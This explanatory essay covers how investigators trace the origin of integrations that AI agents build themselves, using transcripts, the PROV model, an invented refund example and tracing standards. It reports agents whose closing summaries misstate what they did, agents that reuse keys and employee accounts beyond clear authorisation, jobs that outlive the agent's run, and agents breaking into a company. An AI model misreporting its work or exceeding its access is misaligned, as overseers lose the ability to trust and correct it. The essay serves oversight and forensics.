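# Reconstructing what an AI agent built: the provenance of self-composed workflows

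## What is a self-composed agent workflow, and what is its provenance?

A self-composed agent workflow is a sequence of steps and connections between computer systems that an AI agent chose or built while it worked on a task. No person designed it beforehand. For example, an agent with a few general tools, such as a command line and a web browser, can write a script that moves data from one system to another, install the software the script needs, sign in with a key it finds along the way, and schedule the script to run weekly. The provenance of such a workflow is the record of what produced each part of it, from which inputs and on whose behalf.

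People usually want that record after something has gone wrong. Investigators needed it in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The need also arises in ordinary office work, when an agent does roughly what somebody asked and leaves behind a connection that nobody else knows about.

### The parts of an agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that the model on its own has no memory between calls and stops after one answer. It cannot open a file or run a command itself and can only request this in a fixed format, which is known as a tool call. The software around the model, the harness, carries out the tool call, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. An agent is a language model running in this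 loop, and a run is one execution of the agent on one task, from the first input until it stops.

The terms "harness" and "scaffold" have no settled meaning. Hugging Face compiled its glossary after one of its writers asked people at a 2026 research conference to explain them and got different answers. Some engineers use "harness" for the loop that executes tool calls and "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions the model works from. Others use "harness" for everything except the model. The broader sense suits an investigation better because it covers all the code outside the model, where someone can install a recorder.

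The context is all the text the model receives when it produces an output: the instructions, the tool descriptions, and the earlier steps and their results. The harness manages the context throughout the run, so the context at a late step can differ a good deal from the context at the start. Some harnesses also store a long-term memory outside the context and insert pieces of it in later sessions, so a sentence from one run can affect another run weeks later.

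Most harnesses write a transcript. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines this as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. The definition comes from testing, where engineers set up the harness to record every step; an agent in everyday use may keep less. Anthropic also separates the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the outside world when the attempt ends. An agent may report a successful flight booking in its last message while the airline's database holds no reservation, so an investigator has to check both the transcript and the outcome. Running the task again is a poor substitute for either, because model outputs vary from run to run and a second attempt may produce a different workflow.

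### Three degrees of self-composition

Agents differ in how much of a workflow they make themselves, and this affects where the evidence ends up.

In the mildest case, people supply a fixed set of tools and the agent only chooses the order in which to use them. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) distinguishes systems that follow a path fixed by prewritten code from systems in which the model directs its own steps and tool use. (Anthropic uses "workflow" only for the first kind, so by its definition "self-composed workflow" would be a contradiction.) It recommends agents for open-ended problems, where nobody can predict the number of steps or write down the path in advance. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction in scientific computing: a traditional workflow follows a static path, while an agent's path depends on data that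 arrive during the run and on its earlier decisions. Somebody wrote and documented each of the fixed tools, but that documentation doesn't include the order in which the agent called them or the values it passed. The transcript is the natural place to look for both.

At a further degree, the agent writes a short throwaway program to join its tools, perhaps to pull a list out of one system, reshape it and load it into another, and runs it once. The workflow's logic is then in a file that was created during the run and may not be kept afterwards. A single tool call to run the script can cover hundreds of operations, and a harness that records only tool calls will store the command and whatever the script printed. If the agent wrote the file through another tool call, the transcript may also contain the program's text, which lets a reader work out what the program should have done, but not necessarily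 what it did.

The furthest degree is a lasting integration, a connection between systems that keeps working after the run ends. Even a good record of the agent's own processes may not be enough to trace its effects back to the agent. An operating system can track which process started which, so an investigator can often follow a chain from the agent's program to its effects. According to *AgentLoupe* (2026), a proposal for monitoring agents from inside the operating system, that chain breaks when the agent stores something that an unrelated process later triggers. For example, if the agent schedules a job, the system's scheduler launches it after the agent has exited, and only the files the agent wrote still link the job to the agent.

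Some agent software has built-in scheduling. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes experiments with OpenClaw, a framework for agents that stay switched on. An OpenClaw agent can schedule jobs for particular times, and these jobs can run in sessions separate from the main one and send their results to a chosen channel. An agent could in principle keep itself going by writing its next steps into such a job. But the scheduled jobs in these experiments often failed to start, so they are weak evidence that agents were sustaining long projects this way in early 2026. However, a job that an agent gives to an ordinary system scheduler does not depend on built-in scheduling.

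### What people leave behind when they build the same thing

When people build an integration inside an organization, they usually leave records: a ticket requesting it, a design, a commit (a saved change to the shared code, with an author and a date) that a colleague reviewed, and the name of the owner who is responsible for it afterwards. They create these records because the organization's procedures require them at each stage, not to help a future investigator.

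*PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard data model for provenance, uses the consortium's own publishing rules as an example. Every working draft needs a publication request to the webmaster, and the first version of a document also needs a transition request that the director approves. Keeping these requests with the drafts lets auditors check that people followed the procedure. An agent that goes straight from a goal to a working connection passes through no such checkpoint unless someone has added one.

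Workflows built by agents and by employees differ in degree. Employees also write scripts they never mention, and an agent that submits its code through normal review leaves a reviewed commit, as a person would. But an employee can often still explain a forgotten script they wrote. A model has no memory between calls, so if asked later, it generates a new explanation that may not match what happened.

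### An invented example: the Monday refunds

In an invented example, someone at a company tells an agent to post last week's refunds to the finance channel every Monday. The agent finishes the task in 40 tool calls, six of which matter later.

| Step | What the agent does | What that means |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Reads a forum page with a code sample | Text by a stranger enters the context |
| 14 | Finds an API key in a settings file | An API key is a secret string that gives a program access to a service |
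| 21 | Installs a public package | A package is ready-made code that someone else published |
| 26 | Writes a script | The script is the code that joins the systems |
| 33 | Creates a webhook under an employee's account | A webhook lets one system send data to another automatically, here to post messages |
| 38 | Schedules a job | The job will start without the agent |

After 45 days, someone finds customer data in a channel open to contractors. The job may have posted six or seven times by then, once each Monday.

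The instruction was short and harmless, and it mentioned no forum, key, package or webhook. The run includes all three degrees of self-composition. The agent chose the order of its 40 calls. The script it wrote at step 26 could have been throwaway code, but the schedule at step 38 made it part of a lasting integration, along with the key, the package and whatever the agent had taken from the forum.

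### The W3C PROV model

A case like this requires a way to record who or what produced each item. PROV, a family of W3C specifications that includes *PROV-DM*, provides one, and later work on AI agents builds on it. Moreau and Missier define provenance as a record of the people, institutions, entities and activities involved in producing, influencing or delivering a thing. The model has three basic types: entities, activities and agents. An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity's existence or another agent's actions.

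"Agent" has a much broader meaning in PROV than in AI. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013), the plain-language guide to the standard, allows an agent to be a person, a piece of software, an organization or even an inanimate object. Souza and colleagues, who extended PROV to AI systems, accordingly made "AI agent" a subtype of the PROV agent. In the refund case, the PROV agents include the AI agent, the person who gave the instruction, the employee whose account holds the webhook, and the company.

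PROV relations connect the three types and have past-tense names because they describe what has happened. An investigation relies mostly on five of them.

| Relation | Meaning | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity began to make use of an entity | The run used the forum page |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity finished producing a new entity | The script wasGeneratedBy the run |
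| wasDerivedFrom | An entity arose by transforming, updating or building on an earlier one | The script wasDerivedFrom the code sample, if the agent built on it |
| wasAssociatedWith | A PROV agent had a role in an activity and some responsibility for it | The run wasAssociatedWith the AI agent |
| actedOnBehalfOf | One PROV agent acted for another, which keeps some responsibility | The AI agent actedOnBehalfOf the person who gave the instruction |

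The "if" in the third row is needed because a log that shows the agent reading the forum page at step 9 and writing the script at step 26 does not establish that the script came from the page. Moreau and Missier warn against this inference with the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. A chain of use and generation is necessary for derivation but not sufficient, since the earlier thing must also have influenced the later one. PROV has no test for that influence, so whoever writes wasDerivedFrom into the record has to establish it by other means.

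Two further parts of the model fit self-composed workflows well. One is the plan, a set of steps that someone intends to follow in an activity. In one *PROV-DM* example, an operator runs a workflow that a separate designer drew up, and the record includes both people and the design. The refund run has no separate designer, but Moreau and Missier treat a plan as an entity with its own provenance, partly because plans change over time, so a record can show a plan that the run itself generated halfway through. The other part is wasStartedBy, which links an activity to the thing that triggered it and, where known, to the earlier activity that produced the trigger. The Monday posting wasStartedBy the scheduler entry, which the refund run generated. An investigator can use this relation to record the link missing from the operating system's chain of processes, but someone still has to find evidence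 for it.

PROV also treats a set of provenance statements as an entity, so a record can show who made the statements and when. This is useful to an investigator because an entry the harness wrote automatically and an explanation the model produced about itself do not deserve the same trust.

### What an investigator has to establish

When customer data turns up in the wrong channel, an investigator has to answer four questions: what happened, which run and which artifact caused it, why the agent did it, and who authorized it. An artifact is anything a run leaves behind, such as a file, a webhook or a scheduled job. Each question needs different evidence, and an investigator can have a well-supported answer to one without being able to answer another.

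To establish what happened, the investigator needs to know which records reached the channel, on which Mondays, and who could read them there. This has to come from the channel's messages and access list, because the transcript of the original run can at best show what the script was meant to post.

To find the run and the artifact, an investigator works backwards from a message to the webhook that delivered it, to the script that called the webhook, and to the run that wrote the script. There may be no obvious sign that an AI agent was involved. The webhook is under an employee's account and the scheduler started the job, so the first name the investigator finds may belong to a person who had nothing to do with it.

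It is harder to establish why the agent did it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, distinguishes between what happened in a run, what influenced an outcome, and what evidence supports that outcome. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. The customer data might have reached the channel because the forum's code sample fetched whole records, because the package behaved in a way the agent did not check, or because the agent picked the wrong channel. A log can show that each of these inputs was present, but reading it is not enough to show that the result would have been different without one of them. The survey makes the same point about claims of responsibility in general.

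Authorization gets less attention in the technical literature. Souza and colleagues list four queries that a provenance record of an agent should support: which input led to a decision, how the decision steered the workflow, which later outputs it affected, and where faulty data came from and spread. None of the four covers who gave permission. PROV has the relation actedOnBehalfOf for this purpose, but Moreau and Missier deliberately leave its strength open. In their example, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for the university. All of them bear some responsibility, but the record does not specify how much each bears. The person who wrote the refund instruction plainly authorized a weekly post about refunds. Whether that covered using a key that happened to be in a settings file, or a webhook in the name of an employee who may never have heard of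 it, depends on the company's rules and on what people had told the agent it was allowed to do.

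## Why is the origin of an agent-built integration hard to establish?

An investigator can open the refund integration's script, look up its webhook and read its scheduler entry. It is harder to trace those parts back to the run that made them and to find the reasons for each choice, even when nobody has tried to hide anything. Five factors contribute to this difficulty, and each can remove a different fact from the refund case. Even a complete record has the problem of dependency explosion, which means that it contains far more possible causes than real ones.

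### No earlier design exists

When an integration that people designed goes wrong, an investigator can compare it with the design. If the design specifies weekly totals and the script posts customer records, the mistake is in the script. The agent built the refund integration from only a one-line instruction, which doesn't specify whether to post totals or full records. An investigator can't tell from that instruction whether the agent planned to post the records or departed from a plan.

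*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) suggests that an investigator would have trouble filling the gap with knowledge of how agents usually do such a task. Across 143,209 transcripts, the study found that combinations of model, harness and settings with nearly equal success rates can work in reproducibly different ways, so there is no standard path to compare with. These habits persisted across code repositories and programming languages, so an investigator might at least be able to tell which kind of agent built an unexplained workflow. That would narrow the search to a product, but not to a particular run.

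An agent may state its own plan, sometimes more than once in a session. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, looked for plans in 5,851 coding sessions that developers had recorded in their own repositories. They could compare a plan with the log of actions in only 2,646 of them. In 535 sessions the agent had written both a task list and a prose plan, and the two agreed poorly, scoring 0.275 on average, where 1 is full agreement. The task lists typically came early and followed the user's request, while the prose plans came after the agent had read some code. Someone who finds one plan in a transcript may therefore have missed another that differs from it.

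Documentation and tests can also record what the code ought to do, but agents tend to write documentation late and may write no tests at all. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) examined 33,097 pull requests (changes submitted for review) by agents. Among those with several commits that changed both code and documentation, the code came first 4.7 times more often than the documentation. A description written after the code can repeat the code's mistakes. For *Knowledge as Code*, Monperrus (2026) searched his own workspace for repositories that agents had written entirely. Of the 41 he found, 33 had no tests, although he had asked for tests in his standing instructions to the agents.

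### The reason may lie in something the agent read

Suppose the script from step 26 requests full customer records where refund totals would have been enough. That request may come from the forum's code sample, the model's training, or the result of a test call. The script runs the same way in each case. Unless the agent mentioned the forum page in a comment, the file contains no sign of it, and the investigator cannot tell whether a stranger's code sample shaped the company's software.

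Monperrus measured how often such a link can be recovered. His collection holds 29,260 transcripts from the coding agents he used between February and October 2026. In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, he searched 24,957 edits to saved code and data files for distinctive strings, such as long identifiers and numbers, that had first appeared earlier in the session.

- 11.6% of the edits contained a string that first appeared in the output of a program the agent had run.
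- 31.4% contained strings that first appeared in existing files the agent had printed, and none from a program's output.
- 57.0% had neither link.

When Monperrus paired each session with an unrelated one, only 0.12% of edits matched, so coincidence explains few of these links. But the method misses any influence that leaves no shared string, such as a failure that prompts the agent to add an error check. He attributes the 57.0% to the model's prior knowledge, a category that also includes anything the agent read through tools other than the command line, such as a forum page opened in a web browser. The collection also comes from a single developer, who mostly wrote research prototypes, so the percentages may be quite different in a finance department.

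Comparing meaning can catch some borrowing that exact string matching misses. *LMLineage* (2026) describes a tool that finds the best-matching passage in each document an agent received for each sentence the agent writes. This works for paraphrases, but a good match doesn't prove that the agent used the passage. Code for fetching records looks much the same everywhere, so the forum sample and the package's manual might match the refund script equally well.

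Some of an agent's choices have no source in its context. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) treats it as a warning sign when an agent invents a value for a tool call or settles an ambiguous request arbitrarily, because the action can't be traced to anything the agent was given. In the refund example, the company might have two finance channels, and the agent might simply have picked one. A search for the reason would then find nothing, and the result would look much the same as if a record were missing.

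### Scripts, sandboxes and contexts disappear

The Monday job keeps running, but much of what the agent used to build it may be gone, because agents write a lot of code that they never save. In Monperrus's collection, 25.8% of the lines of code (351,518 of 1,364,208) belonged to programs that agents ran once without saving them to a file.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, found that agents often rewrite throwaway scripts they have already written. They studied 1,200 transcripts of agents repairing software, covering 300 tasks and four combinations of agent and model. Claude Code wrote a near-duplicate of an earlier script in 20.67% of tasks. Mini-SWE-Agent, a simpler open-source agent, did so in 51% to 68%, depending on the model. One reason is that a throwaway script leaves no file to reuse. Claude Code's built-in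 instructions discourage it from creating files unless they are absolutely necessary, and most of its repeated scripts were throwaway. This also leaves fewer files for an investigator to find.

In the refund case, the script on disk may be the last of several versions. If an earlier version sent a test message containing real customer data, the surviving file would contain no trace of it, so the investigator would not know whether the exposure began during the run or with the first Monday job.

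Research on agents that make their own tools shows that how easily a tool's origin can be traced depends partly on the system's design. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes LATM, a framework in which one agent writes a Python function with test cases and another agent uses it, and CREATOR, which turns abstract problems into scripts. According to *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026), the tools that CREATOR and similar methods produce are typically one-off and are not kept, while Voyager, an older system, accumulates its tools. The system in *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) turns written operating procedures into tools, which its developers check against labelled cases from production. Because each of these tools is based on a written procedure, its origin is much easier to establish.

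The environment an agent ran in can also disappear. Harnesses often execute an agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that may last only as long as the task. When Monperrus selected old commands to rerun, he had to exclude 2,747 because they used a session's scratch directory that no longer existed.

The context also changes during the run. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) gives two reasons for shortening it: a model can process only a fixed amount of text at once, and its reasoning often gets worse well before that limit. Delegation has a similar effect. Hu and colleagues note that Claude Code hands exploration to subagents (helper agents with their own contexts), which return summaries rather than the code they retrieved.

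In the refund run, the forum page from step 9 may therefore have survived only as a sentence in a summary by step 26. Someone reading the transcript from the beginning sees the whole page and may wrongly assume that the model still had it when it wrote the script. The same can happen to an instruction. SC Media, a trade publication on computer security, lists lost safety constraints as a common point where an agent's actions go off course. If somebody had told the agent early in the run to leave out customer names, the transcript would contain the instruction, but that alone would not show that the model still had it at step 26.

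### The systems share no identifier

The refund integration leaves entries in at least five logs. The harness identifies the work by a run number, the operating system by process numbers, the scheduler by a job name, the refund system by the API key, and the chat service by the webhook and the employee's account. By default, none of these identifiers appears in the other logs, so the investigator has no record that the entries belong to the same piece of work. The investigator can try to match them by time, but other jobs probably also start at nine on Monday morning.

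*AgentSight* (2025) addresses part of this problem on a single machine. It monitors the encrypted traffic between the agent and the model, which shows what the agent intended, and system calls, which are programs' requests to the operating system. It collects both using eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the core of the operating system. This kind of monitor cannot observe activity inside an outside chat service, which is where the webhook is in the refund case.

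Joining the records of several machines by their network connections tends to create false links. *HADES* (2024), a system for investigating attacks on company networks, therefore divides activity by logon session, so that each action belongs to one login. An agent's work could be separated the same way if the agent had its own logins, but an agent that borrows an employee's account has none.

Useful log entries from the integration could also help, but agents seem unreliable at providing them. In a study of 4,550 pull requests summarized in *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025), agents often handled logging inconsistently. Human developers corrected many of the problems during review, but nobody reviewed the refund script.

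### One agent's output becomes another's input

Suppose a month later a different agent has to write a weekly complaints report. It finds the refund script in a shared folder and copies the part that fetches full customer records. Its transcript shows that it read a company file, which looks like a respectable source. The forum page appears only in the transcript of the earlier run. To find it, an investigator has to discover that an agent wrote the file, identify the run and read that run's transcript. Until then, nobody knows that the two integrations share a fault or where the fault came from.

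Long-term memory can carry information between runs in the same way. The refund agent might store a note that the finance channel is internal and safe for customer data. If a manager later admits contractors to the channel, the note stays the same even though the reason for it no longer holds. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) addresses this problem by having the agent record the reasons for each stored verdict. In the main experiment, this was nearly as safe as rechecking everything and required 37% fewer checks, but it worked only to the extent that the agent had recorded its reasons.

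Agents can also turn past runs into skills, which are files of instructions that the harness supplies to later runs. Hu and colleagues had agents write skills from their own transcripts to save money. The instructions tended to be low-level and tied to the runs they came from. These skills cut costs by at most 22.32%, compared with up to 41.73% for skills that people wrote. The study was about cost, but it also matters for provenance because an accidental detail of one run can become an instruction for many others.

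None of these studies counts the undocumented webhooks and scheduled jobs that agents have left running in real organizations. SC Media says that most organizations lack a detailed registry of what each agent should be able to do, but gives no figures. Any estimate of how common the refund situation is would therefore be a guess.

### Dependency explosion

Now suppose that nothing is missing and the investigator has a complete record of the refund run. If the harness keeps the full history in the context, as in the agents that *AttriGuard* (2026) describes, every earlier step is a possible cause of every later one. Step 2 has one possible cause among the steps, step 3 has two, and step 40 has 39. The total is

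1 + 2 + … + 39 = 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 possible edges.

Perhaps five of the possible edges, less than 1%, explain the Monday message. The code sample (step 9), the key (step 14) and the package (step 21) went into the script at step 26, and the script and the webhook (step 33) went into the job at step 38. The edge from the forum page is still uncertain. The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the run's length, so a run of 200 steps has 19,900.

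Indirect influence is harder to trace. There are 28 steps between the forum page and the scheduled job, and any subset of them could form a chain linking the two, which allows 2²⁸ routes, or about 268 million. With so many possible routes, "the page came earlier and could have mattered" is a weak finding.

In *AgentTrails*, Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) marked the true dependencies in ten agent transcripts by hand and found 234, or about 23 per transcript. They counted a dependency only when a later tool call used an earlier output, so a page that only changed the agent's general approach would not be included. Transcripts differ in length, so the average can't be compared directly with the 780. They also note that raw transcripts rarely state dependencies and that the order of events is a poor guide to them, because neighbouring calls may be unrelated and a late call may reuse something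 from many steps before.

Researchers who investigate computer break-ins faced this problem long before AI agents existed. They build provenance graphs from the operating system's audit log, which records how processes use files and network connections. The log doesn't show what happens inside a process, so an investigator has to assume that each output may depend on every input the process received earlier. This problem is called dependency explosion or dependence explosion. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) notes that the resulting graphs can have more than a million edges.

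*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) gives an example. A user with an email program and a web browser open visits 11 websites and views 14 emails in 29 minutes. One email contains a malicious link, and the browser downloads a harmful program. In a graph built from the standard audit log, the browser has received data over more than 200 connections, any of which could be the source. Sorting by time doesn't help, because the connection closest to the moment the browser wrote the file is to Google.

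Lee and colleagues' solution, BEEP, splits a process into smaller units. Many long-running programs spend most of their time in a loop that handles one email, page or request per round. Lee and colleagues found this structure in all 94 long-running programs they examined. BEEP uses a few training runs to locate the loop, then modifies the program to log where each round begins and when one round passes data to another through memory. An investigator can then link a file to the round that produced it and to the few inputs of that round.

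| What the researchers traced | Edges with the standard audit log | Edges with BEEP |
|---|---|---|
| The source of the harmful program | 354 | 23 |
| The effects of a break-in | 2,135 | 4 |
| A leaked secret file | 51 | 6 |
| 100 randomly chosen files, average | 786 | 67 |

The 2,135 edges in the second row came largely from a single shared file. The intruder had altered the user's command history, which every new command-line session reads, so everything the user did afterwards appeared to depend on the break-in. A shared folder or memory that many agents read could have the same effect. The standard log worked well for tracing the break-in back to its source, because that path contained only short-running processes, which rarely cause a dependency explosion.

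BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4%, but someone has to train it on each program and modify that program. *SoK* (2023), a survey of system auditing by Inam, Chen and colleagues, describes later ways of finding the units, such as developers' notes in the source code, user interface events, or log messages the program already writes. These methods typically rely on assumptions about how the program works or on someone's willingness to change it. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020) concluded that existing methods only mitigate the problem and that the fundamental remedy would be to collect finer-grained data. *ProGQL* (2025) still described the analysis as prone to explosion, because it mainly infers a dependency from one event happening before another.

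An agent also runs in a loop, but I don't expect treating each step as a unit to help much within a run. BEEP depends on most rounds handling unrelated inputs, while an agent's harness is designed to pass earlier results into each new step. The transcript is already divided into steps, and that division still leaves the 780 edges.

Splitting the history is more useful when one long-lived agent program handles many separate tasks. Ten tasks of 40 steps each, treated as one history, have 79,800 possible edges. If each task starts with a fresh context and no shared file or memory connects the tasks, the number falls to 7,800.

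### Do people leave better records?

There is a good argument that agents make this work easier. People often build things without writing down why, and Monperrus says that a developer who tries a command before writing code leaves no trace of it, whereas an agent's transcript keeps the command and its output. He doesn't measure what developers leave behind. His claim is also a little too strong, since many command-line programs keep a history of what the user typed, but that history usually omits the output, which often led to the next decision.

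*Inference after coding agents* (2026) shows what a full transcript makes possible. Coding agents analyzed data from Card and Krueger's well-known research on minimum wages, and the transcripts showed that they generally explored the data before writing any scripts. This matters because classical statistical guarantees can fail when an analyst looks at the data before choosing the method. With a human analyst, readers usually have to rely on what the analyst tells them about the order of events. (The prompt had partly encouraged the agents to look first, so the result says less about what they do unprompted.)

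Logging tools can also connect finished code to the session that produced it. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public repositories whose developers had switched on such a tool. The tool saves the transcript, links it to a commit and records who or what wrote each line. Someone who finds a suspicious line can then read the conversation behind it, which most human commits don't allow. However, these developers are early adopters who chose to record themselves, and the link depends on a commit, which doesn't exist when an agent creates a webhook in a chat service.

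The agent's record is better only if the transcript includes the text of the scripts and the results of the tool calls, survives until somebody needs it, and can be found from the artifact. The agent's closing summary is a poor substitute. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that these summaries referred to about one action in eleven, and that a model given only the summary could recover roughly a fifth of the log. Their count is strict because it matches each claim to at most one action, so "I ran the tests" covers one test run even if there were ten. More worrying for an investigator, the summaries resembled the stated plan more closely when the agent had departed further from it.

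Even a full transcript often contains little about the agent's reasons. Only 11.5% of the sessions in that study included any of the model's reasoning text, and the passages were typically very short. In the refund case, a complete transcript would quickly show that the key came from a settings file, which an employee might misremember after 45 days. But if the agent had two finance channels to choose from and wrote nothing about the choice, the transcript would not show why it picked the one that contractors could read, though an employee who had made that choice might still be able to explain it.

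## Which logs record an agent's work, and can they be trusted?

An agent's run can leave records in six places: the harness, the company that serves the model, the programs that supply the agent's tools, the operating system, the network, and each outside service the agent uses. These logs cover different parts of the run and have different owners. The harness transcript usually contains the most, but it may be the easiest for the agent to alter. Cryptography can reveal whether someone has changed a log, but an unchanged log can still be false or incomplete.

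### What each layer records

The harness transcript is the best single source for what the agent read and requested. However, it records little of what a script does after it starts, and it stops when the run ends. Whoever operates the harness controls the transcript. On a developer's laptop, the transcript is often an ordinary file that the agent's own commands could overwrite.

The model provider receives the input of every model call and generates every output, so its log can show what the context contained at a particular step, after any shortening. A transcript may not show this. But the provider learns about tool results only from what the harness sends back. If the harness wrongly reported that a webhook existed, the provider's log would contain the same mistake. The provider also decides how much of the log to keep and who may see it.

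Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which a separate program, called an MCP server, offers tools to the agent. Some companies also require every call to their tools to pass through a gateway. The server or gateway can record the arguments it received, the credential it used and the reply, but not what the agent does by another route, such as the command line. In practice, this record is often missing. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, calls MCP servers black boxes and says that developers can usually see only the agent's side of a call. Whoever controls the server, which may be the company or an outside vendor, also controls its log.

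An operating-system audit log records process, file and network activity, including that of a running script, and it keeps recording after the agent has stopped. It normally leaves out the contents of files and messages, and it doesn't record the reason for a command. The machine's administrator controls the log, and if the agent ran in a vendor's sandbox, that administrator works for the vendor.

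Network logs record the addresses, times and sizes of connections, but little else, because most traffic is encrypted. Even so, unusual traffic can be the first sign of trouble. Infosecurity Magazine describes a test at the UK's AI Security Institute in which monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network, and the team contained the incident within an hour. A company's network team or its cloud provider usually holds these logs.

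Finally, each outside service has its own audit log. The chat service's log shows when someone created the webhook and under which account. The log is the best evidence of what happened in that service, and an agent without administrator rights there can't rewrite it. However, it gives the employee's name and may contain nothing about an agent. The vendor controls the log and decides which parts customers can see.

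The table applies this to the refund run. It assumes that the harness keeps full content, that the agent reached the chat service through an MCP server, and that it did everything else with a browser and a command line on a company machine.

| Step | Transcript | Provider's log | MCP server | Operating system | Network | Outside service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9: reads forum page | Page text | Page text, as the harness passed it on | Nothing | Browser's connection | Connection to the forum | The forum's own web log |
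| 14: finds API key | File contents | File contents | Nothing | Settings file opened | Nothing | Nothing yet |
| 21: installs package | Command and output | Command and output | Nothing | Installer's processes and files | Download | Perhaps a download log |
| 26: writes script | Script text | Script text | Nothing | New file | Nothing | Nothing |
| 33: creates webhook | Request and reply | Request and reply | Request, reply and credential | Connection to the MCP server | Connection to the chat service | New webhook, employee's account |
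| 38: schedules job | Command | Command | Nothing | Changed scheduler entry | Nothing | Nothing |
| Mondays: job posts | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Scheduler starts the script | Connections to both systems | Use of the key, posted message |

Only the transcript and the provider's log contain the script's text, and neither has an entry for the Monday posts. The logs that cover those posts don't show why the script fetches full records. An investigator therefore has to join logs from both groups, which share no identifier by default. The IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, an outline of proposed standards work, describes the same gap, in which system logs, tracing and authorization records each capture one aspect and there is no common way to correlate them across domains.

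### Traces, spans and the OpenTelemetry conventions

Software engineers usually join such records by tracing. A span is a timed record of one operation, such as a tool call. It includes its own identifier and the identifier of the operation that called it. A trace is a set of spans that share a trace identifier. The refund run might produce one span for the whole run, 40 spans below it for the tool calls, and more below those for the work they started in other systems. The tree shows which operation called which, but not where information went, so it doesn't connect the forum page to the script, which belong to two sibling spans.

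OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes widely used formats and software for tracing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* set out names for the fields in a span about a model call or a tool call, so that different products can record the same thing in the same way. These are the main fields in the version of April 2026:

| Field | What it contains | Level |
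|---|---|---|
| gen_ai.operation.name | Kind of operation, such as "chat" or "execute_tool" | Required |
| error.type | Kind of error | Required after an error |
| gen_ai.conversation.id | Session that a model call belongs to | Required when available |
| gen_ai.request.model, gen_ai.response.model | Model requested, model that answered | Required if available; recommended |
| gen_ai.tool.name, gen_ai.tool.call.id | Tool, identifier of the call | Recommended |
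| gen_ai.tool.call.arguments, gen_ai.tool.call.result | What went into the tool and what came back | Opt-in |
| gen_ai.input.messages, gen_ai.output.messages | Text sent to the model, text it returned | Opt-in |
| gen_ai.system_instructions | Standing instructions to the model | Opt-in |

Opt-in means the software should leave the field out unless somebody switches it on. With the default settings, the span for step 33 might show that a tool called "create_webhook" ran for 400 milliseconds without an error, but not which channel it connected. Steps 14, 21, 26 and 38 all used the command line, so they could appear as four spans with the same tool name and different times. An engineer can use such spans to find out why a run was slow, but they don't contain enough detail to reconstruct a workflow.

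OpenTelemetry leaves content out because it is often large and sensitive, which creates storage costs and legal problems. For production systems where these problems matter, it recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access rules, and putting only a reference in the span. The April 2026 text still listed a common format for those references as a to-do.

The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to them in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. One replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". OpenTelemetry asks software built for version 1.36 or earlier to keep its old format by default, so an investigator who searches only for the new name could miss valid records. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to their own repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they still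 had "Development" status there in August, with no official release. A companion document, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, has the same status.

An investigator could not learn from any of this who approved the webhook. The conventions have fields for an agent's identifier, name and version. TinyFish points out that these fields identify the software that ran, but not who authorized it to act or within what limits. TinyFish says this is because the intended reader is a developer looking for a fault rather than an auditor.

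### How a trace identifier travels, and where it stops

A trace can cover several systems only if each one passes the identifier to the next. The World Wide Web Consortium's Trace Context standard defines a short text for this, called traceparent. OpenObserve gives its four parts as a version, a trace identifier, the identifier of the calling operation, and flags. A typical value looks like this:

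`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

At step 33 the harness would start a span and place this text in its request to the MCP server. The Model Context Protocol reserves a place for it in a part of the request called "_meta". The server reads the text, starts a span with the same trace identifier, and records the harness's span as the parent. If the server then contacts the chat service over the web, it can send the identifier in a header.

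Any program on this route can drop the identifier. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, part of the documentation for the protocol's Ruby software, guarantees that the identifier reaches the developer's code unchanged, but the developer still has to connect it to a tracing system. Google Cloud similarly advises that any application without a suitable library must pass the identifier on itself. The chat service, which another company runs, may ignore the header or not share its spans.

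Scripts that the agent runs directly can receive the identifier through an environment variable, a named setting that a new process normally inherits from the process that starts it. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers*, which had reached "Release Candidate" status, describes this method for command-line tools and batch jobs. OpenTelemetry's libraries don't start processes themselves, and the project makes the application's owner (for an agent, the harness developer) responsible for passing on the variable.

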